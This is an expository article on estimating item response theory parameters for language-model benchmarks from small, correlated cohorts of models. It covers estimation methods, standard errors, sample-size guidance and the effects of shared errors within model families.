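# Calibrating item parameters from small, correlated populations of language models

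## Item parameters and how they are estimated

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that describe the chance that a test taker answers a question correctly, using one number for the test taker's ability and one or more numbers for the question. Educational testing bodies have used it for decades to build examinations. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, where the test takers are language models and the questions or tasks of a benchmark are called items. An average score gives every item equal weight, whereas IRT separates the difficulty of the items from the ability of the test taker. Evaluators can therefore compare language models that answered different items, or build a short test from the most informative ones.

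All of this depends on knowing the items' parameters. Estimating them from the responses of a set of models is called calibration. This is awkward in AI evaluation because a benchmark may have thousands of items but only dozens of models to calibrate them on, whereas an examination board typically calibrates a modest number of questions on thousands of pupils. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used an unusually large collection of 172 models, but still had 217,268 items, more than a thousand for every model. Many of the models in such collections also share a base model, a developer or training data.

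### Three response models

The simplest response model is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the ability of the language model and b the difficulty of the item. Both are in logits, the logarithm of the odds of passing. When θ equals b the chance is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it. The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability near that point:

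$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c, the chance that a very weak model passes by guessing:

$$P(\text{pass}) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Take one item of difficulty 1 and three models with abilities of −1, 1 and 2. Their chances of passing are:

| Ability | 1PL | 2PL, a = 0.5 | 2PL, a = 2 | 3PL, a = 2, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
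| −1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

With a discrimination of 2, the item separates the weakest model from the strongest almost completely, while with 0.5 it barely separates them. Adding a floor of 0.25, which suits a question with four options, raises the weakest model's probability of a correct answer from 0.02 to 0.26. It also changes the meaning of the difficulty b, which becomes the ability at which that probability is halfway between the floor and 1.

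Each extra item parameter must be estimated from the same data, which is one pass or failure per language model. Truong and colleagues fitted all three response models and found that the 2PL and 3PL did no better than the 1PL. They attributed this to the small number of test takers.

Many papers write the exponent as aθ + d, where d equals −ab. Published discriminations are also not always on the same scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) multiplies a by 1.702, so a discrimination of 1 in its results is a slope of 1.702 in the formulas above.

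### Origin and unit

The responses don't determine where zero lies on the ability scale. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and so each predicted probability. The 2PL also leaves the unit undetermined, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations gives the same predictions. The usual remedy is to require that the abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (Chen and Zhang, 2020, *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis*). An analyst can also put the constraints on the items or on a reference group of test takers. In the 1PL, the slope of 1 already sets the unit and only the origin is free, so fixing the standard deviation at 1 is a substantive assumption about how widely the abilities spread.

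Under this convention, an item with a difficulty of 1 lies one standard deviation above the average ability of the language models in the calibration cohort. Takayama and Shimizu, for example, standardise on the eligible entries of a public leaderboard, separately for each subject, and warn that the resulting scales are not comparable across subjects. If the evaluator adds a batch of stronger models and recalibrates, an item's estimated difficulty falls even though the item is unchanged. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, lists the choice of models among the decisions that shape the ability scale. Two calibrations are therefore comparable only after one has been shifted and stretched to match the other's scale.

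### Fitting the parameters

Calibration would be easy if evaluators knew the models' abilities, because they could run a logistic regression of passes and failures on ability for each item and read a and b off the fitted curve. They do not know the abilities, and the estimation methods differ mainly in how they deal with that.

Joint maximum likelihood treats both abilities and item parameters as unknown constants and searches for the values that make the observed responses most probable. The teaching text *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE* describes how the software alternates between the two. It starts by giving all items the same parameters. It then estimates each ability as if those parameters were true, re-centres the abilities, estimates the item parameters as if those abilities were true, and repeats these three steps until the estimates converge.

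The method is known to be inconsistent, meaning that its item estimates converge on wrong values as the number of examinees grows. On a test of fixed length, each new examinee adds an unknown ability and only a handful of responses with which to estimate it. The errors in the ability estimates therefore don't shrink as more examinees take the test, and they bias the item estimates.

With only two 1PL items, joint maximum likelihood doubles the true difference in difficulty, even with a million examinees. Only examinees who pass exactly one item carry information about the difference. If the difficulties differ by one logit, 73% of these examinees pass the easier item, whatever their abilities, because ability cancels out of the comparison. Joint maximum likelihood places each of them midway between the two difficulties, where a one-logit gap would give only a 62% chance of passing the easier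 item. It therefore estimates a gap of two logits, which reproduces the observed 73%.

The bias from joint estimation shrinks as tests get longer. Wright and Douglas proposed multiplying the estimates by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of items, and they argued, according to *Accuracy of Rasch model item parameter estimation*, that this removes most of the bias once a test has more than 20 items. The factor is 0.5 for two items and 0.999 for a thousand. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) cite the inconsistency of joint estimation as their reason for not using it on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 items in 57 subjects, with 1,000 models. The objection is weak for a test that long. The classical result assumes that the number of items stays fixed while the number of examinees grows, and Chen and Zhang describe later work showing that a version of the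 joint method with bounded estimates converges when both numbers grow.

That later work also shows that the average squared error of the fitted probabilities shrinks in proportion to one over the number of models or the number of items, whichever is smaller. School tests usually have fewer items than test-takers, but an AI evaluation may have 50 models and 10,000 items. The number of models is then the limit, and writing more items does not make the estimates for existing items more precise. Because the 1PL formula is symmetrical in models and items, the two-item argument also applies to two models. With an unlimited supply of items, joint estimation puts the gap between the two models' abilities at twice its true size.

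Marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method in educational testing, removes the abilities from the list of unknowns. The analyst assumes that they come from some population distribution f, usually a normal one, and averages over it:

$$L = \prod_{m} \int \Big[ \prod_{i} P_i(\theta)^{y_{mi}} \, (1 - P_i(\theta))^{1 - y_{mi}} \Big] f(\theta)\, d\theta$$

In this formula, m indexes models, i indexes items, and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximisation, works on a grid of ability values. It weights each grid point for each model by how well that ability value explains the model's responses. It then calculates the expected number of passes at each grid point, refits the item curves to those numbers, and repeats these steps. The number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of models, and the estimates are consistent if the population assumption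 holds.

The benefit of marginal estimation is less clear for a benchmark. It averages over the models' abilities, which thousands of items already determine well, but does not constrain the item parameters, which a few dozen responses determine poorly. The population is also hard to define. Takayama and Shimizu describe language models as an evolving and nonrandomly selected population, and adding models to the cohort does not reveal the population's ability distribution.

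Bayesian estimation puts distributions on the item parameters too. The analyst chooses a prior distribution for each parameter before seeing the data, then combines it with the responses to obtain a posterior distribution. If an item has few or uninformative responses, its estimated parameters stay close to values that are plausible under the prior.

Two common methods for computing the posterior are Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of parameter values that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the spread of the draws measures the uncertainty. It is slow on large response matrices. Variational inference is faster. It approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions, often an independent normal for each parameter. Its speed makes it popular for benchmarks. For example,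 *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, uses the variational package py-irt to fit a 1PL to each dataset. The independent version ignores correlations between errors in different parameters and tends to understate uncertainty. This problem is minor with a thousand models but more serious with a dozen, when the uncertainty is much of what the analyst wants to know.

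Paquin and Jain also used variational inference, with standard normal priors on abilities and difficulties and a half-normal prior on discriminations. Their fitted difficulties ranged from −5.00 to 7.12, with a standard deviation of 2.24, compared with 1 under the prior. Each item had 1,000 responses, enough to move the estimates well away from the prior, but a small cohort would move them much less.

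### Items with no finite estimate

Suppose all three models from the table pass an item. Under the 1PL, with abilities held at −1, 1 and 2, the probability of that outcome is 0.17 at a difficulty of 0, 0.68 at −2 and 0.98 at −5. It keeps rising as the difficulty falls, so maximum likelihood has no finite estimate. The responses show that the item is easy for these models but put no limit on how easy. If every model fails an item, the likelihood instead keeps rising as the difficulty increases. Ability estimates have the same problem when a test taker has a perfect score, which *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* illustrates with a likelihood curve that keeps rising.

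The estimate of discrimination can fail in a similar way when an item splits the models perfectly by ability. If the model at −1 fails, the models at 1 and 2 pass, and the difficulty is set to 0, the probability of this pattern is 0.47 with a discrimination of 1, 0.91 with 3 and above 0.999 with 10. A vertical step fits best, and it fits equally well anywhere between −1 and 1, so the data don't determine the difficulty within that gap either.

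Three models can produce eight patterns of passes and failures on an item. If their abilities are −1, 1 and 2, the only pattern that gives a finite and positive estimate of 2PL discrimination is the one in which the middle model passes and the other two fail. The share of patterns with no finite estimate is smaller in larger cohorts, at 18 of 512 for nine models of distinct ability. But the patterns are not equally likely. If each of nine models independently has a 90% chance of passing an easy item, all nine pass it 39% of the time, which leaves no finite estimate. Evaluators most want highly discriminating items, but these are also the most likely to split a small cohort perfectly into stronger models that pass and weaker models that fail, which again leaves no finite estimate.

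A third failure occurs when items have almost no slope. Takayama and Shimizu fitted item parameters to the MMLU responses of about 6,500 model entries, and 46 of the 100 abstract algebra items and 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items had an estimated discrimination of zero. Software that uses the intercept d calculates difficulty as −d/a, which can take almost any value when the slope a is close to zero. A large cohort does not solve this problem, because the items do not separate these models along the fitted scale.

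Analysts can handle this problem in several ways, each of which affects the results. Truong and colleagues deleted items to which all models responded identically. This is harmless for comparing the models in the cohort, but it discards the items that all current models fail, which may be useful for testing next year's models. Chen and Zhang describe capping the estimates at a fixed bound, so that every item that reaches the bound receives it as its estimate. A prior, or the weak penalty on large values that Takayama and Shimizu use, gives a finite estimate for every item. If all models passed an item, the distance of its estimate below the weakest model depends on the prior.

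### Two independence assumptions

Each of the two products in the marginal likelihood above depends on a different assumption. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) state the two assumptions separately in *Item Response Theory*.

The inner product over items assumes local independence, which means that among test takers of the same ability, passing one item is independent of passing another. Two questions on the same reading passage can violate this assumption, because a reader who misunderstands the passage will probably miss both. Near-duplicate questions in a benchmark have the same effect.

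The outer product runs over test takers and assumes that they are independent draws. Examination boards can usually rely on this, apart from cheating, but it is doubtful for language models. The standard errors of item parameters depend on the same assumption. When Takayama and Shimizu compute the uncertainty of an item, they allow any dependence among the responses of a single model but assume that different models are independent, and they note that related models can violate this. Asking one model the same question many times does not help, because it reduces the noise in that model's response without adding a new respondent.

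### Similar ability and shared errors

Two models can be related in two quite different ways, with different effects on calibration.

A base model and its lightly fine-tuned copy may both sit near 0.4 on the ability scale. The response model allows this because it doesn't require abilities to differ. If each model makes its own errors on individual items, their responses are valid evidence about the items, even though the two models are not independent draws from a population of abilities.

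Models of similar ability all provide evidence about the same stretch of the scale. If a cohort is bunched at an ability of 0 and passes an item 73% of the time, a discrimination of 1 with a difficulty of −1 predicts that rate, but so does 2 with −0.5, or 0.5 with −2. Distinguishing between these pairs requires responses from models elsewhere on the scale. Difficulty estimates are also less precise when the item lies far from the cohort. Under the 1PL, a model at 0 provides less than a fifth as much information about an item at 3 as about an item at 0. Standardising the abilities then hides the bunching. If a cohort spreads half as widely as a broader one, setting its standard deviation to 1 doubles every distance on the scale and halves every discrimination.

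The second kind of relatedness is shared error on particular items. Models with the same training data may all have memorised one question, or all have learned the same false fact. Their responses to that item then agree more than their abilities and the item's difficulty can explain, and this does break the independence assumption. A common way to write it adds a term to the logit of passing:

$$\text{logit}\, P = a_i(\theta_m - b_i) + \delta_{i,f(m)}$$

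The new term δ is the family item effect, the amount by which models in family f, the family of model m, do better or worse on item i than their abilities predict. Suppose the item has a discrimination of 1 and a true difficulty of 1, all the models in the cohort come from one family and have ability 1, and the family effect is +1. The models pass 73% of the time instead of 50%, and calibration puts the difficulty near 0. Adding a thousand more models from the same family makes the estimate look more precise but leaves it wrong by one logit. Adding models from other families would help because their effects on the item differ and partly cancel. Since models in the same family share an effect, the effective number of models can be far below the actual number.

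Educational testing calls such an effect differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when it is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reading passage on a topic with which one sex has more experience. If a model family did one logit better than predicted on every item of a 1PL test, that would be one more logit of ability rather than DIF, so analysts can measure DIF only relative to other items or to some other fixed reference.

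The amount of differential item functioning (DIF) found between model families also depends on how much of the difference between them is first counted as ability. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) estimates family effects only after adjusting for several dimensions of capability. The number of dimensions was chosen from candidates between 1 and 256 by how well each predicted held-out data. A family that is strong in mathematics would show DIF on mathematics items if the model had a single ability dimension, but little or none if mathematics had its own dimension. According to the paper, the remaining DIF is a statistical separation between families and does not establish that an item is unfair or that family membership caused the difference.

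There is good evidence that language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On HELM, Stanford University's collection of evaluations, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement on that leaderboard was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture, other things equal. This agreement is not quite the quantity that matters for calibration, because a plausible wrong option also attracts unrelated models, and calibration on right and wrong scores would count that as difficulty.

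In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) fitted a response model, subtracted the predicted chance of success from each actual response, and correlated the residuals between models. The correlations were strongly positive when the response model left out item difficulties. Including difficulties removed most of the correlation on both HELM and a Hugging Face leaderboard, and some pairs became slightly negative. Taken alone, this would suggest that related models do little harm to calibration.

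Jo and colleagues' second experiment undercuts that reading. When they calibrated on OpenAI's models alone, the leftover correlations among those models looked like noise. As they added models from other developers, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared. They also trained 40 random forests, a simpler type of prediction program, on one income-prediction task and found the same pattern when they added logistic regressions and neural networks to the cohort. In a homogeneous cohort, many items look very easy or very hard because the fit attributes the models' shared successes and failures to item difficulty. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the models on HELM err independently or are too alike for the method to detect their dependence. If an evaluator's models all come from one family, small leftover correlations are therefore not evidence that the independence assumption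 holds.

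## How many examinees calibration needs

Item parameters estimated from a small cohort of language models would have large errors even if the models made mistakes independently. An evaluator can calculate the size of those errors from the response model before collecting any data. The result is a best case, because mistakes shared within model families make the errors larger.

### The standard error of a difficulty

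Suppose the 1PL holds and the evaluator already knows the abilities of the N models in the cohort. A long benchmark comes close to this, since thousands of other items pin down each model's ability. The logarithm of the likelihood of the responses to one item is

$$\ell(b) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} \big[ y_m \ln p_m + (1 - y_m) \ln (1 - p_m) \big], \qquad p_m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b)}}$$

Differentiating once and then again with respect to b gives

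$$\ell'(b) = \sum_m (p_m - y_m), \qquad \ell''(b) = -\sum_m p_m (1 - p_m)$$

Maximum likelihood sets the slope ℓ′ to zero, so it picks the difficulty at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. The curvature ℓ″ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks there. The standard error is one over the square root of its size:

$$SE(b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_m p_m (1 - p_m)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N p (1 - p)}}$$

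The last form applies when all the models have the same chance p of passing. It gives these standard errors, in logits:

| Models | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

An estimate falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. With thirteen models, the difficulty of even a well-matched item can therefore be estimated only to within 1.1 logits either way. For a model whose true chance of passing is 50%, an error that large would change the predicted chance to 25% or 75%. Halving the error takes four times as many models. Difficulty is even harder to estimate for items that nearly every model fails. At a pass rate of 2%, the standard error is 1.0 logits even with 50 models. The formula is for data with one pass or failure per model. Takayama and Shimizu also simulate calibration on recorded probabilities,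 which carry more information.

The formula is too optimistic for small cohorts because it describes large samples. If 13 models each have a 10% chance of passing an item, there is a 25% chance that none of them pass, which leaves the item's difficulty with no finite estimate. If all 13 models have an ability of 0, the item's true difficulty is 2.2. One pass gives an estimate of 2.5, two passes give 1.7 and three give 1.2, so a single response can change the estimate by about 0.8 logits.

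Real cohorts also vary in ability, which puts some models further from the item's difficulty and makes each response less informative on average. Thissen and Wainer (1983) tabulated the resulting standard errors in the technical report *Item Response Theory: Some Standard Errors*. They assumed normally distributed abilities with a standard deviation of 1 and, as above, treated the abilities as known. For a 1PL item with a slope of 1, their standard error is 2.20/√N at a difficulty of 0, 2.94/√N at 2 and 4.09/√N at 3. They described such figures as lower limits because real data never fit a response model exactly.

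### Discrimination and the guessing floor

Discrimination is harder to estimate because it is a comparison. A difficulty can be read from how many models pass, but a slope depends on how much more often the stronger models pass than the weaker ones. If the difficulty is known, the information about a is

$$\sum_m p_m (1 - p_m)(\theta_m - b)^2$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty contributes nothing to the estimate of the item's discrimination, because its chance of passing is one half whatever the discrimination is. A model whose ability is far from the difficulty contributes little, because it almost always passes or almost always fails. When the discrimination is 1, the most informative models are 2.4 logits above or below the item's difficulty. If abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the difficulty is at their mean, fewer than 2% of models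 are that far away.

In Thissen and Wainer's tables, an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 has a standard error of 2.63/√N for its discrimination, where N is the number of examinees. With 50 models the standard error is 0.37, so the 95% range runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, and the item could be nearly useless or very good. Reducing the standard error to one tenth of the discrimination takes about 690 examinees. For an item with a discrimination of 2, the standard error rises to 4.06/√N, or 0.57 with 50 models.

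Estimating a slope also makes the difficulty less certain when the item lies away from the centre of the cohort, as with the item that 73% of models pass, because a change in one estimate can partly offset a change in the other. A 1PL avoids this by fixing the slope. The problem also disappears for an item at the centre of a symmetrical cohort, where the 1PL and 2PL difficulties have the same standard error.

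The table below shows Thissen and Wainer's values converted to a cohort of 50 models. Each figure is the standard error of the difficulty for an item with a discrimination of 1 and no real guessing. With 1,000 models, each standard error would be about 4.5 times smaller.

| Response model | Difficulty −2 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 2PL | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
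| 3PL | 3.89 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The 3PL's estimates are worst for easy items. Only models with almost no chance of knowing the answer reveal the floor, and the cohort contains few of those when the item is easy. The floor is then poorly estimated, and its error carries over to the difficulty, because a higher floor can be offset by moving the curve to the right. For an item with a true floor of 0.2, a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the standard error of the floor is 3.60/√N with N models. This is 0.51 for fifty models, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1, and still 0.11 for a thousand.

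Thissen and Wainer also asked how many examinees would bring the standard error of a difficulty down to 0.05 in the worst case, for items with difficulties between −2 and 2. With a discrimination of 1.5, they needed 2,500 examinees for the 1PL, 7,500 for the 2PL and 67,000 for the 3PL. They concluded that almost any other strategy was better than estimating the floor without restrictions. They suggested, among other things, testing whether all items could share a single floor. For a benchmark of four-option questions, an evaluator could fix the floor at 0.25. This is an approximation, because a plausible wrong option can make weak models score below chance, but it removes the parameter that adds by far the most to the number of examinees needed.

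### What the rules of thumb tolerate

The best-known guidance for the Rasch model is also the most permissive. In *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, Linacre (1994) recommended 30 examinees for most purposes if an item's difficulty need only be within one logit of its stable value with 95% confidence, and 50 for 99% confidence. By "stable value" he meant the value that repeated calibrations with similar examinees would settle on. For difficulties within half a logit, he recommended 100 examinees for 95% confidence and 150 for 99%.

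These numbers come from the formula derived above. Linacre took the standard error to lie between 2/√N, for items that about half the examinees pass, and 3/√N, for items with pass rates near 13% or 87%. At 99% confidence the error can reach 2.6 standard errors, so keeping it below one logit takes between 4 × 2.6² = 27 and 9 × 2.6² = 61 examinees. He rounded this range to 50. For high-stakes tests he asked for at least 250, and for "adverse circumstances" 500.

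Wright and Tennant (1996), in *Sample Size Again*, gave almost the same advice in reply to a textbook's requirement of 200 people for a Rasch analysis. They wrote that 50 people were enough for an error of one logit and 200 for half a logit, both at 99% confidence, and that 30 were enough for a pilot study. Finch and French (2019), in *A Comparison of Estimation Techniques for IRT Models With Small Samples*, considered 1PL estimates reasonably accurate with samples as small as 100.

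One logit is a generous allowance. Linacre defended it partly by arguing that a logit corresponds to about one grade level in many school applications. He also cited Wright and Douglas, who found that random difficulty errors of up to half a logit hardly affect examinees' scores once a test has more than 20 items. The errors average out, which is a good argument if the purpose is to score examinees, but a much weaker one if an evaluator wants to know which items are too hard for current models, or picks a handful of items by their estimated difficulty.

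Linacre's calculation for the 99% rule covers one item at a time, although he framed the rule as confidence that no item is off by more than a logit. On a benchmark of 10,000 items, about 100 difficulty estimates would be off by more than a logit even if the rule worked perfectly. He also advised having at least eight correct and eight incorrect responses to an item before trusting its difficulty to within a logit, which is impossible for any item with a cohort of 13 models.

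Thissen and Wainer used essentially the same mathematics but reached a much stricter conclusion. They wanted standard errors of 0.1 or less, which takes about 500 examinees for a reasonably discriminating 1PL item. They warned that with fewer than 500, anything more than the integer value of a difficulty may be misleading. Both sets of authors agree that the standard error is about 0.4 with 30 examinees, and disagree only about whether that is good enough.

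The usual figures for the 2PL and 3PL come from simulations, in which the researcher knows the true parameters. In *Recovery of two- and three-parameter logistic item characteristic curves*, Hulin, Lissak and Drasgow (1982) simulated 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examinees taking tests of 15, 30 and 60 items, then estimated abilities and item parameters together, as an evaluator would have to. They judged 500 examinees and 30 items adequate for some purposes under the 2PL, but called for 1,000 examinees and 60 items for highly accurate estimates under the 3PL.

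Hulin and colleagues needed 500 examinees for a 2PL and Thissen and Wainer needed 7,500 because the two studies measured different errors. Hulin and colleagues compared the whole estimated curve with the true curve, in units of probability, and a curve can be accurate even when its parameters are not. For example, suppose one item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 2, and another has 0.8 and 2.45. For any ability between −1 and 1, the probabilities of passing the two items differ by no more than about 0.03, but at an ability of 4 they are 0.88 and 0.78. Calibration on models with abilities between −1 and 1 could easily confuse the two items. This would do little harm to predictions for similar models, but more to predictions for much stronger ones.

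Large-sample theory gives a rough limit on the error this standard allows. If abilities are known and the response model is correct, the squared error of a fitted curve, averaged over the examinees, is at most k/(4N), where k is the number of item parameters and N is the number of examinees. The typical error is therefore at most 0.032 for a 2PL with 500 examinees and 0.027 for a 3PL with 1,000, so both recommendations limit it to about three percentage points. With 50 models, the limit for a 2PL is ten percentage points.

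Swaminathan and Gifford were more optimistic about the 3PL. In a paper in *Proceedings of the 1979 Computerized Adaptive Testing Conference* (Weiss, 1980), they reported excellent estimates of difficulty and the guessing floor from only 1,000 examinees and 20 items. This may be partly because their software, LOGIST, restricted the floor and the slope to plausible ranges, while Thissen and Wainer's discouraging figures apply to estimation without such restrictions. The conference discussant, Bert Green, pointed out that each entry in Swaminathan and Gifford's tables came from a single simulated data set, so only the general trends were trustworthy.

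| Source | Response model | Examinees | Error tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linacre | 1PL | 30 | Difficulty within 1 logit, 95% confidence |
| Linacre | 1PL | 150 | Difficulty within 0.5 logits, 99% confidence |
| Wright and Tennant | 1PL | 200 | Difficulty within 0.5 logits, 99% confidence |
| Thissen and Wainer | 1PL | 500 | Standard error of difficulty about 0.1 |
| Thissen and Wainer | 2PL | 7,500 | Standard error of difficulty 0.05, worst case |
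| Hulin and colleagues | 2PL | 500 | About 0.03 in the probability of passing, by the bound above |
| Hulin and colleagues | 3PL | 1,000 | About 0.03 in the probability of passing, by the bound above |

### Lord's case for a false model

Items differ in discrimination, so the Rasch model is usually false. Frederic Lord's book chapter *Small N Justifies Rasch Model* (1983) argues that an analyst with few examinees should sometimes use it anyway. Lord had presented the argument at a 1979 conference.

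He started with ordinary regression. Suppose an analyst predicts an outcome from five variables whose true multiple correlation with it is 0.40. With only 60 cases, the fitted equation will typically predict new cases no better than the average outcome does. The equation has the right form, but errors in its coefficients cancel the benefit.

When an analyst scores a test, the item discriminations serve as those coefficients. Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability. Under the 2PL, the best score is the sum of correct answers, each weighted by its item's discrimination. Lord asked how many examinees the analyst needs before estimated weights beat equal weights when the 2PL is true.

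To keep the exercise realistic, he took item parameters from the responses of 3,000 sixth-grade pupils to a vocabulary test and treated them as the truth. The discriminations ranged from 0.4 to 1.8. He built tests of 5, 10 and 15 items and calculated how accurately each method would estimate the expected number of correct answers for an examinee outside the calibration sample.

On one of the 10-item tests, the plain count was 85% to 93% as efficient as the weighted score with perfectly known weights, so weighting could improve the estimates only a little. For weak examinees on that test, at an ability of −2, the plain count had an error variance of 1.28. The weighted score had an error variance of 1.32 when its weights came from 100 examinees and 1.23 when they came from 300, so the two methods were equal at roughly 200. At an ability of 0, the weighted score already had the lower error variance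 with 100 examinees. Across all the 10- and 15-item tests, the number of examinees the weighted score needed to match the plain count ranged from below 100 to about 300. For a five-item test, it reached 3,000 at one ability level.

Lord concluded that the Rasch score may be slightly better when fewer than 100 or 200 examinees are available. The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers only tests without guessing, and its variance formulas are large-sample approximations. Most importantly, it concerns errors in examinees' scores, and Lord said that item difficulty should be studied in a similar way.

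The same reasoning can be applied to difficulty using Thissen and Wainer's tables. For an item with a true discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 2, in a standard normal cohort of known abilities, a 1PL with its slope fixed at 1 would estimate the difficulty at about 1.1. More models would not remove that error. A 2PL would be right on average, but its standard error is 9.75/√N, or 1.4 with 50 models. Its total error, including both bias and random error, falls below the 1PL's only at about 120 models. For an item with a discrimination of 1.5 and the same difficulty, the 1PL estimate is about 2.6, and the break-even point is about 20 models.

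Items therefore differ in how many models they need before the 2PL improves on the simpler response model, and an evaluator cannot tell in advance which items need more. With a panel of nine models, the simpler model is the safer default for estimating difficulty. But its small standard errors leave out the bias from the wrong slope, so they make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

### Simulations built on AI benchmarks

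The rules above come from human testing, where, unlike in AI evaluation, examinees vary smoothly in ability and tests have perhaps 60 items. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, plotted the scores of 66 models on MMLU and 72 newer models on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Sixty-six independent models would give a standard error of 0.25 logits for a well-matched item, which half of them pass, and 0.41 for an item that a tenth pass. By Linacre's standard, 66 independent models are enough to place the well-matched item within half a logit at 95% confidence. If shared errors reduced the effective number of models to 20, that item's standard error would rise to 0.45.

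*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of calibration under such conditions. The researchers took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks, then simulated response matrices under three common response models. Like real evaluations, the simulations have few models, many items, and abilities that may be skewed, clustered or multi-peaked. Because the researchers generated the responses, they could compare the estimates with the true values.

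One simulation study compared four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies under 18,000 conditions. The tools were marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator, which is a network with separate branches for models and items. The study examined whether each tool was computationally feasible and whether it gave reliable model rankings, performance predictions and item characteristics.

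All of the tools had limitations. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could handle the size, but could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. An evaluator with 50 models and 10,000 items may therefore need fast software because there are so many items, but get untrustworthy results from it because there are so few models.

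Separate evidence supports the same conclusion about py-irt, a popular tool. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared its own estimation method with py-irt and with mirt, a package that uses expectation-maximisation. On simulated data, py-irt was substantially less accurate than the other two, and the researchers dropped it from their analysis of real benchmarks. They were promoting a competing method, and the result may reflect py-irt's implementation more than variational inference in general. Still, it is a reason to check a py-irt calibration against another estimator before using its item parameters.

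Some of the damage from non-normal abilities would occur with any estimator, but whether it occurs depends on the items' difficulty. Suppose four fifths of the models sit half a standard deviation below the mean and the rest two standard deviations above it, so that abilities still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under a 2PL with a discrimination of 1 and known abilities, the standard error of the estimated difficulty is 11.1/√N for an item of difficulty −2, compared with 5.7/√N in a normal cohort. The evaluator would need almost four times as many models for the same precision. For an item of difficulty 2, the error is 4.5/√N, which is lower than in a normal cohort because the strong models' ability matches the item's difficulty.

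Marginal maximum likelihood usually assumes that abilities are normally distributed, which can also damage calibration. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) notes that theory seldom implies a normal distribution. Human test scores are rarely normal either. The paper cites a survey by Micceri in which only 19 of 440 large-sample distributions were reasonably close to normal. But scores depend on the items as well as the examinees, so skewed scores don't prove that abilities are skewed. On a benchmark that has become too easy, strong models will bunch near the top even if their abilities are well spread.

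When every model answers every item, errors in the difficulties cannot change the ranking under a 1PL, because the ranking follows the number of correct answers. Calibration errors can change the ranking when the evaluator estimates discriminations and weights items by them, or when models answer different items.

The warning from Jiang, Kwon and colleagues is probably too mild for real cohorts. Their simulations use standard response models, which generate each simulated model's answers independently once its ability is fixed, so they leave out families that share a false belief or a memorised question. The simulations isolate the effects of cohort size and ability distribution, and an evaluator must also account for shared ancestry.

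Small cohorts can still support coarser judgements. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues correlated success on individual MMLU items with models' scores on the remaining items. One item had a correlation of 0.84, another −0.07 and a third −0.45. With 66 independent models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.12, so the second item could easily have a weak positive relationship to ability. The third item's correlation is more than three and a half standard errors below zero, which is enough to justify checking the question and its answer key.

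## Nine models: a small panel and the choice of response model

With one response from each of nine independent models, the difficulty estimate for even a well-matched item would have a standard error of 0.67 logits. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, nevertheless calibrated hundreds of items on a panel of nine models. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, partly compensates for the small panel by giving each model every item 40 times. They also published several checks on the calibration, whose results do not all agree.

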